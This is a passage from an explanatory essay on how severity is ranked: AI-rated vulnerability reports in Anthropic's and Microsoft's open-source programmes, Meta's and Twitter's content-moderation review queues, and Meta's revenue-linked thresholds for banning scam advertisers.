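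Most of the models in that test are also old. The researchers postponed a full test of the newest ones because of the cost, but they tried Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on four reports. In one, a website let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 with a version that separated the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effects. It was 2.4 with an earlier version that stated outright that the reporter had not claimed a takeover.

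Opus's reasoning was plausible, since changing the email address is a familiar way to steal an account. The two published scores for the flaw were 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD, so the human assessors' scores differed even more than those from different versions of the prompt. Whether a score should include harm that nobody has demonstrated is partly a policy question, and using a better model won't settle it.

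Arithmetic errors are easier to fix, because ordinary code can calculate the score from the model's answers. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), the score an untrained small model wrote matched its own CVSS answers for only 3.4% of flaws. The calculated scores were even further from the official ones on average, because the underlying answers were wrong too. Opus made no arithmetic errors on its four reports.

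### Anthropic's open-source programme

The largest body of public evidence on how a 2026 model rates flaws comes from Anthropic's own scans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. Of those 1,752, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

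That leaves 165 false alarms and 493 real flaws that the model had overrated, or 31% of the real ones. This is respectable for a first pass and probably good enough to decide what a human expert should look at next, but it would be a poor basis for telling maintainers which flaws are emergencies.

These checks covered only findings that the model had put near the top, so they could reveal only ratings that were too high. They can't be used to estimate how many of the other 16,817 deserved a higher rating. To find out, the firms would have to review a random sample of the flaws that the model rated medium or low, which would take time away from the apparent emergencies.

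Anthropic chose the projects, which it describes as software that underpins much of the internet "and much of our own infrastructure". It has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Both criteria are sensible and probably overlap a good deal, but neither would lead Anthropic to an obscure program that a few hospitals depend on. Anthropic also decided to send critical and high-severity findings to maintainers first. Nobody else has rated a finding before the firms review it, so Claude's own rating presumably determines much of what the firms see first.

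The pace also depends on how much the firms can review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that its staff contact maintainers based on each flaw's severity and how many reports the maintainer already has. Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for each flaw, from Claude, the firm and the maintainer. The maintainer's rating comes last, and many maintainers never publish one.

Maintainers can also ask for findings that no firm has checked, and this weakens the severity-first order. Of the 1,129 unchecked findings that Anthropic had sent by May, Claude rated 175 (15.5%) high or critical, compared with 27% of all its findings. By November, reports without outside review made up nearly two-thirds of the total.

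| Step, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
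| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Some of the 629 patches may belong to the 3,225 reports that skipped review, so dividing the patches by the 1,862 reviewed reports, which gives 34%, may not give the patch rate for reviewed reports. The table doesn't show how many patches came from each group, so it can't be used to calculate whether outside review makes a fix more likely.

The two routes together covered at most 9,601 findings, which leaves at least 28,365 candidates, or about three-quarters, that no firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. Many may be false alarms or trivial. Another 4,147 findings had passed review but had not gone to maintainers by that route. Others had already reported some of these bugs, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because of limited capacity.

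Removing duplicates has also proved difficult. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had therefore received some bugs from Anthropic twice. The opposite mistake, treating two different flaws as one, would be harder to notice because one of them would disappear from the list.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had sent them, or 14%. Anthropic had already responded to this sort of concern, saying that it was still early in the usual 90 days developers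 get to fix a flaw before it becomes public, that some patches appear without an announcement, and that maintainers were overloaded.

Delaying the publication of details is a reasonable precaution, because attackers could use them. Anthropic has since published much more. By 2 November, its dashboard linked the findings to 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site that hosts many of the projects, and gave details of flaws whose waiting period had ended. Outsiders could also use a ledger to check those details against a fingerprint recorded earlier. But the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Its 7,349 entries are fewer than one in five of the candidates, so Schneier's complaint still applies to what Anthropic leaves out. The share of flaws with patches was 12% in November and had not risen, although that figure covers all severities and includes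 recent reports.

### What maintainers put first

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. They also receive reports from other sources. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), an official of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week, but by March some were getting hundreds at once. Many of the people sending them could not answer follow-up questions about the flaws.

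AI makes reports much cheaper to produce than to check. Stenberg quotes Contrast Security's example of an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. Contrast sells security tools and may have picked a stark case, but even a tenth of that ratio would be a heavy burden on volunteers. The evidence attached to AI reports needs checking too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers reject 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (steps or code meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.14% of others.

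*SoK* (2026), a study with authors at NIST and Université Grenoble Alpes, examined a decade of public records. It found that disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 and a growing share were rated high or critical, but the time from report to fix had not noticeably changed. Companies that fix their own code can move faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open source's reliance on volunteers. Flaws in a paying customer's code may therefore get fixed sooner than worse flaws in a volunteer's, whatever order a model proposes.

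Stenberg's curl project allows a closer comparison of a model's judgment with a maintainer's. In May, a report based on Mythos listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl. Stenberg and the project's security team accepted one, at low severity. They called another "just a bug" and rejected the other three because the documentation already described the behaviour. The list also missed many flaws. A later release fixed 18 medium- and low-severity flaws that a community effort found after the Mythos report, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

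Late in October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans enrolled projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first result, an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The maintainers confirmed five, all at low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

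Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the 94% in Anthropic's wider programme, but curl's maintainers considered only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated nearly all the findings as low severity, so it had not exaggerated how serious most of them were. The disagreement was over whether such minor problems counted as vulnerabilities at all. Other projects might accept a larger share, because experts have examined curl's code unusually thoroughly and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity flaws.

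They raised it partly to cope with the volume of reports. In his weekly note of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions about ten new reports a day, which took up most of the week. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he complains that AI models find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and he proposes rejecting more reports of flaws that do not hurt any actual user or application. This is a different objective from finding everything the code could be made to do wrong. Stenberg surely knows curl's users better than a model does, but with billions of installations, nobody can know every way people use it.

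The project can't ignore low-severity flaws. If it refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one. Since 26 October it has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, in the hope that outsiders will help, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, which harms existing users. Outsiders do gain some say in the ratings. In Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), the project invites anyone to comment on them and promises to reconsider if someone makes a convincing case that a dismissed bug is a vulnerability.

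Maintainers have commercial interests as well. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues against ignoring AI-generated reports, because they are typically accurate and ignoring them would leave users exposed. Stenberg adds that a few project members sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases. Here the commercial interest favours fixing flaws, though perhaps especially those that affect paying customers.

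### Sending fewer reports

In the MDASH pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried giving maintainers much less to read. Only 99 of the thousands of raw findings reached a maintainer, which is at most about one in twenty.

A Chinese-language account, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model made the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then spent about two days on each project, checking by hand that each remaining problem was real and working out a specific fix. They therefore dropped findings they could not confirm, which may have included some real flaws that were too hard to reproduce in the time available.

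By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with 12% of the reports in Anthropic's programme. Fourteen of the fixes had reached official releases. The comparison favours the pilot, which covered six projects instead of 680 and chose them from a list that GitHub already funds. Still, a proposed fix saves maintainers work. A maintainer of the image-processing project ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. Microsoft also had a fairly high success rate when it used MDASH on Linux. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 accepted fixes from 59 reports.

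A high rate of fixes can't show whether the filters discarded the right findings. Microsoft has tested MDASH on past flaws in two Windows components, and InfoQ reports that it found 96% of them in one and all of them in the other. But people had already discovered those flaws, so the test is weak evidence of how well MDASH finds unfamiliar ones. A better check would be to have someone else examine a sample of the findings that the pilot discarded.

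Careful checking is also hard to extend to every project. If the same seven researchers spent two days on each of the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic, they would need 1,360 working days, or more than five years. GitHub and Microsoft could hire more people or automate more of the checking, but for now they have to choose which projects get it.

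## Setting the order of a content review queue

When Facebook relied mainly on user reports, its reviewers handled them in order of arrival. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes how AI replaced that order with a ranking based on severity, virality (how fast a post spreads) and the likelihood of a violation. The ranking covers both posts that users report and posts that software detects. King and Gotimer, who were directors at the company, acknowledged that reviewers would become less likely to look at lower-severity reports about posts that few people saw or shared.

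In its public explanations, Meta defines severity as how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline. Taken literally, this definition leaves out how bad the harm would be. Meta's engineers use the word in a more ordinary sense, for a number representing how serious each type of violation is. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by people who worked at Meta, describes in detail how the company used that number.

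They also describe an earlier change in how Meta divided up its reviewers. Each type of violation, such as nudity or hate speech, once had its own risk score and a fixed share of review capacity, a system that could not adapt when users found new ways to break the rules. The single queue that replaced it lets reviewers work on the most harmful content, but no longer guarantees any type of violation a share of their time. A surge of terrorist videos can push bullying so far down the queue that nobody reviews it, whereas under the old system bullying would have kept its reviewers.

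### How Meta scored a post

Avadhanula and colleagues describe the system as it worked in 2021 and 2022, and Meta may well have changed it since. Many classifiers checked each post, with each classifier looking for one type of violation. Some were machine-learning models trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that flagged certain phrases. The system removed some flagged posts automatically, and the rest competed for the time of human reviewers, who got through about two million posts a day.

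A risk score of 0.8 from one classifier may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another, so the system put the scores on a common scale, a step called calibration. It multiplied each score by a weight and took the highest result:

Predicted severity = the largest value of (weight × risk score) across all classifiers

Each classifier had a separate weight for each range of scores, which the system estimated from posts that people had already reviewed:

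Weight = Σ(risk score × actual severity) / Σ(risk score²)

Suppose a hate-speech classifier gives a post 0.8, and posts with that score have had an average severity of 4. The classifier's weight is 4/0.8, or 5. A nudity classifier gives the same post 0.9, but posts with that score have averaged 1.8, so its weight is 2. The calibrated scores are 4 and 1.8, and the post's predicted severity is 4, although the nudity classifier gave the higher raw score.

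These averages accounted for likelihood because a post that broke no rule counted as zero. If half the posts with a certain score are threats with a severity of 20 and the other half are harmless, their predicted severity is 10. That is sensible, but it puts harms that software struggles to recognise at a disadvantage. King and Gotimer give bullying as an example of what people still need to judge, because so much depends on context. A classifier that often mistakes banter between friends for bullying will get a low weight, and real bullying will move down the queue along with the banter.

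The system learned only from posts that people reviewed, so it could have kept ignoring a type of post that it wrongly rated as harmless. To reduce this risk, it temporarily raised the weights of classifiers for which it had little evidence. Lykouris and Weng argue that this approach is short-sighted because it accounts only for the benefit of reviewing the current post and not for how the reviewer's answer would help the system judge later ones. They would occasionally prioritize a post mainly for what the system could learn from it.

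Meta's staff could also add a priority by hand. After the 2021 final of the European football championship, racist users posted emojis at Black players, and Meta quickly wrote a classifier for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football. Retraining the existing models would have taken longer. This abuse was news around the world, but people who suffer less publicized abuse depend on someone at Meta noticing it.

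### Many viewers or one victim

Meta combined severity with reach in a number it calls integrity value, which measures how much good it does to take a post down:

Integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

A review queue might contain one post with 100,000 expected views and a severity of 1, perhaps viral spam, and another with 2,000 expected views and a severity of 20.

| Constant | Post 1 (100,000 views, severity 1) | Post 2 (2,000 views, severity 20) | Reviewed first |
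|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 60,000 | Post 1 |
| 5,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | Post 2 |

The order switches at a constant of about 3,158. Nothing about the posts has changed, and no classifier has become more accurate.

The constant has the effect of adding the same number of views to every post. If it is zero, a threat that only its target sees counts as having one view. If it is very large, actual views hardly matter and severity determines the order of the queue. Avadhanula and colleagues explain that Meta tuned the constant to give severe posts sufficient priority even if they did not go viral, which required someone to decide how much priority was sufficient.

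Even a constant of 5,000 would not protect every small audience. If only 50 people will see a post with a severity of 20, its value is 5,050 × 20, or 101,000, and it still ranks behind the spam. The number of views is a fair measure of the harm from spam, which wastes a little of each viewer's time, but a poor measure of the harm from a death threat, which mostly harms the person who receives it. A separate constant for each type of violation would handle this better, but the published formula has only one.

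How the live queue used integrity value might matter more than the size of the constant. The queue put first the posts whose value was changing fastest, rather than those with the highest value, following a rule from research on job scheduling that favours jobs for which delay does the most harm. Adding a constant to a quantity does not affect how fast it changes. If post 1 gets 10,000 views an hour and post 2 gets 200, integrity value changes by 10,000 an hour for post 1 and 4,000 for post 2, whatever the constant is. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain whether Meta adjusted the rate to avoid this. If it didn't, the constant would have affected how Meta measured success but not which post a reviewer saw next.

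The severity numbers come from a table that covers every type of violation. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers record which policy a post breaks, and the table presumably turns that into a number. A single cruel joke and a post from a months-long campaign could get the same number, unless Meta's categories separate them. Meta controls the table, and the paper includes neither the table nor the constant. It gives terrorism and child nudity as examples of more severe violations, which few people would dispute. The choices are harder for less severe violations, such as deciding how many views of spam are as bad as one view of a racist insult.

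Avadhanula and colleagues tested the system against Meta's previous ranking for 12 days in August 2021, on about 2.1 million reviews. With the same review capacity, total integrity value rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). To match that, the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, or roughly 400 full-time jobs. This is a worthwhile gain by Meta's own measure, but if the table and the constant undervalue threats in small groups, a ranking that follows them more closely could leave those threats even more neglected. Meta also dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of "world events" (the Taliban took Kabul that week), so the result does not show how well the ranking works in a crisis.

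Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, show how a platform could write such priorities down. In their simulations, a moderator has a target for each of several conditions, such as the amount of harmful content and the level of user activity, and tries to minimise

Loss = Σ weight × (actual value − target)²

plus a penalty for actions that are too harsh or too lenient for the violation. The platform would still choose the targets and weights. If it published them, though, users could see how much activity it was willing to lose to reduce harm.

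### Waiting for someone to report

In January 2025, Meta narrowed what its software looks for. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that filters that used to scan for any violation would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones. Meta would act on other violations only after someone reported the post. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters took a post down. Meta (2026) lists terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams among the priorities.

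Meta mainly argued that it had been removing too many innocent posts. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when Meta was removing millions of posts a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. On those figures, hundreds of thousands of people a day could have lost a post that broke no rule. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's decision to limit automatic flagging to the most severe violations.

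Meta also loosened some of its rules on immigration and gender. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. This dispute was about what should count as a violation, so reducing mistaken removals would not settle it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. Enforcement continued but fell sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million in the same quarter of 2024, and acted on 5.1 million bullying or harassing posts, down from 7.9 million. Some of the drop in hateful-post removals may reflect the looser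 rules.

SMEX, another digital rights group, argues that user reports are less reliable than automatic detection because people judge posts differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently. Since 2025, Meta has relied more on reports before it acts on lower-severity violations. But King and Gotimer said reviewers were less likely to reach low-severity reports about posts with few viewers. If that is still true, someone being bullied by a few classmates has to report the posts and may then get no human review. Meta does still hide bullying and other harmful posts from teenagers without waiting for a report.

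### Did mistakes fall, and did harm rise?

Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), puts the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. If Meta counted mistakes, the total would fall whenever it removed fewer posts, even if its software was no more accurate than before.

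Enforcement precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that are correct, avoids that problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. That looks like a modest improvement on December 2024, when one or two in ten removals were mistakes, although the figures may not cover the same removals. Precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts Meta leaves up.

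Meta publishes prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. Prevalence rose most clearly for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label the sample |
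| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes part of the first rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so the policy probably let more violent material through. But because the labelling changed, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the tripling is real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announced that the company's next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make comparisons over time harder still. Most other types of violation changed little. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

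Stable prevalence is weak evidence that people in small groups are safe. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* explains that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Unlike integrity value, prevalence has no constant to make up for a small audience, so bullying in small groups could get much worse without noticeably changing the published figure.

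### More decisions by AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years, and that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply reviewers. In early tests, the AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also found twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples in the announcement concern impersonation, stolen accounts and a fake shop, and none of the examples concerns hate speech or bullying.

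*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June that large language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. By the end of the year, they were to handle nine in ten for some types of content. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and cites tests in which the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

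If those tests are representative, the models would protect both speakers and targets better than the reviewers they replace. Published figures offer some support for this. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models. But an average can hide a type of violation on which the models do worse. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that others have since described "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and models that miss nuance, particularly outside English.

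Meta and its critics differ most plainly on appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account. In July, Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) reported that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach the final stage, but most users would then gain little from the promise.

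Cheap machine review makes the order of the queue less important, because fewer posts have to wait, and makes the models' instructions and thresholds more important. Since 2025, Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the queue when it is highly confident that they break no rule. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but a person may never review a harmful post that a model wrongly removes from the queue.

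### What Twitter left up

LinkedIn, too, ranks queued posts for reviewers, except for about 10% that it decides automatically, Social Media Today reports. It chose the model that caught the most violations while keeping precision extremely high, so it put avoiding wrongful removals first. For Twitter, now X, there is evidence about the results as well as the method.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still up five months later. After adjusting for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, while hate speech was barely more likely. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and the hateful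 tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, less likely to. Because hateful tweets are rare, the study could have missed small differences in how Twitter treated them. Twitter also changed owners soon after the tweets were posted, so most of the five months fell under the new owner. Still, if Twitter was ranking hate speech by severity and reach, the ranking had little visible effect on which tweets came down.

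No AI model the researchers tried, including GPT-5.1, could remove hate speech automatically without missing much of it or taking down many innocent tweets. Newer models may do better. But even the older classifiers ranked tweets well, putting half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers then simulated a better queue, in which reviewers worked down a list based on predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the staffing that Twitter had reported, this prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied would cost 7.9%.

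Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this well for English, but 7.9% of revenue would be a large expense for most companies. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes slower review than platforms probably use. The simulation measures success by engagement, so removing a threat that hardly anyone except its target has seen counts for little.

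## How revenue and political pressure change thresholds and exceptions

Companies rarely publish how much they care about one harm compared with another. But they have to choose thresholds, and an outsider can sometimes work out from a threshold how a company weighs punishing someone innocent against leaving an offender alone.

### Reading priorities from a threshold

Suppose a platform has to decide whether to ban an advertiser. Let p be the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, W the loss from banning an honest advertiser, and M the loss from missing a fraudster.

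- Expected cost of a ban = (1 − p) × W
- Expected cost of no ban = p × M

The platform should ban the advertiser if doing nothing has the higher expected cost, so when p × M > (1 − p) × W. Rearranging gives the threshold:

Ban when p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful ban is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 80% implies that a wrongful ban is four times as bad, and 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad (0.95/0.05 = 19). A platform that chose 95% on this basis would leave up to 19 fraudsters alone to spare one honest business.

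This inference can fail if the scores are poorly calibrated. If only 80% of the advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters, the platform's actual threshold is 80% and the true ratio is 4. The inference can also fail if the platform chose its threshold because of the law. A company that faces a large fine for every scam ad will ban on weaker evidence, and one that banned customers can easily sue will wait for stronger evidence, whatever its managers think about fraud.

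Milder sanctions also change what a ban threshold implies. Suppose the platform charges suspects more when it doesn't ban them. The choice is then between a ban and a surcharge, so only the harm that remains after the surcharge counts against not banning. If the surcharge halves the harm a fraudster does, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is about 9.5 times as bad as leaving a fraudster entirely alone (plus the small harm of overcharging an honest advertiser).

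The ratio also doesn't show whose losses the platform counted. If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster each do 95 units of damage, counting both in full gives a threshold of 50%. But fraudsters pay for ads, and if the platform subtracts 90 units of that revenue from the harm, a miss counts as only 5 and the threshold rises to 95/(95 + 5), or 95%. An outsider who sees only the 95% can't tell this platform from one that takes great care not to hurt honest businesses.

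### Meta's bar for banning advertisers

In November 2025, Reuters began reporting on internal Meta documents (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned it about $7 billion a year.

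Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising, but from 2024 Meta added a "penalty bid" that made it more expensive for them to win auctions for ad space on Facebook and Instagram.

Because of the surcharge, the ratio of 19 probably overstates how reluctant Meta was to act. According to Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, tests after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still won its auction, which made up for some of the lost sales without making the people who saw those ads any safer.

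Meta had other rules besides the bar, and they varied with how much the advertiser spent. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because an advertiser that runs 50,000 ads will collect more mistaken strikes than one that runs 100. A fair rule would therefore use the share of ads that break the rules. But Reuters describes a limit on the number of strikes, and raising that limit for advertisers that spend more gives a large fraudster more chances to find victims.

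In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told colleagues that "we have specific revenue guardrails". By comparison, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it thought carried a higher legal risk. If each blocked ad had cost Meta everything it earned from that ad, the team could have removed less than 4% of these ads before reaching the limit. In practice it could have removed more, since another advertiser usually buys the space.

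A limit of this kind changes which offenders a team deals with first. To prevent the most harm within the limit, the team has to rank fraudsters by harm per dollar of lost revenue. A fraudster who spends $1 million and does 10 units of harm would then come before one who spends $10 million and does 50. Once the team reached the limit, it would also have to leave alone advertisers above the 95% bar, so the bar would no longer be much evidence of how Meta weighed its mistakes.

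In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that gave people a bad experience. It told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. In October 2024, executives presented chief executive Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to focus on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. Both approaches gave low priority to people who lost money to other kinds of scams in countries where executives didn't expect regulators to act soon.

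### Meta's reply

Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* includes a longer version of the statement, which adds that the documents focus on Meta's efforts to measure the problem and leave out the full range of its response.

Stone said that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on safety, and then went ahead with that spending. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He denied that Meta had a policy of acting only when forced to, and said it had substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen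 by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. He said Meta fights scams because its users, honest advertisers and the company itself don't want them.

The documents give some support to his account of the 0.15% figure. In 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had brought in a combined $67 million a month. If that figure is right, losing them would have used up the whole six-month allowance in about two months. Executives also aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be hard to do under a strict 0.15% cap. The limit may have applied to only one team, or been relaxed in clear enough cases.

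The fall in user reports is less convincing. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Given that record, Platformer questions how much a decline in reports means. The doubt is reasonable, because people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. The number of removals is also ambiguous, because it rises both when enforcement improves and when there are more scams to remove.

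### What regulators, courts and Meta have done since

Meta has substantially changed its position on verifying advertisers' identities. According to the Reuters stories, it had earlier decided not to verify every advertiser unless the law required it. It expected universal verification to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk local businesses.

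Meta had already acted quickly in Taiwan when missing a fraudster became expensive. Regulators there told the company they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. The Taiwanese government says investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also built its own AI scanner and a portal for reports. In Meta's own tests, verification in Taiwan and Singapore had an immediate effect of up to 29%. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta showed the blocked ads more often.

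The European Union may raise the cost much further. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and how likely scam ads were, and had done too little about them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested remedies including advertiser verification, easier reporting and better training for reviewers. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025 (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026), so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. Meta had been expecting penalties of up to $1 billion. The company "firmly" rejects the findings and points to the 159 million scam ads and 16 million scam-related accounts it removed in the last year.

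American courts have so far said more about who can be liable than about whether the documents are accurate. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two rulings by a federal judge on the same day in March. The judge let plaintiffs pursue a claim that Meta's generative AI tools had helped fraudsters improve their ads, but dismissed a claim that its algorithms had spread such ads. In June, a California judge threw out an investors' suit over the AI tools because federal securities law barred it, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*.

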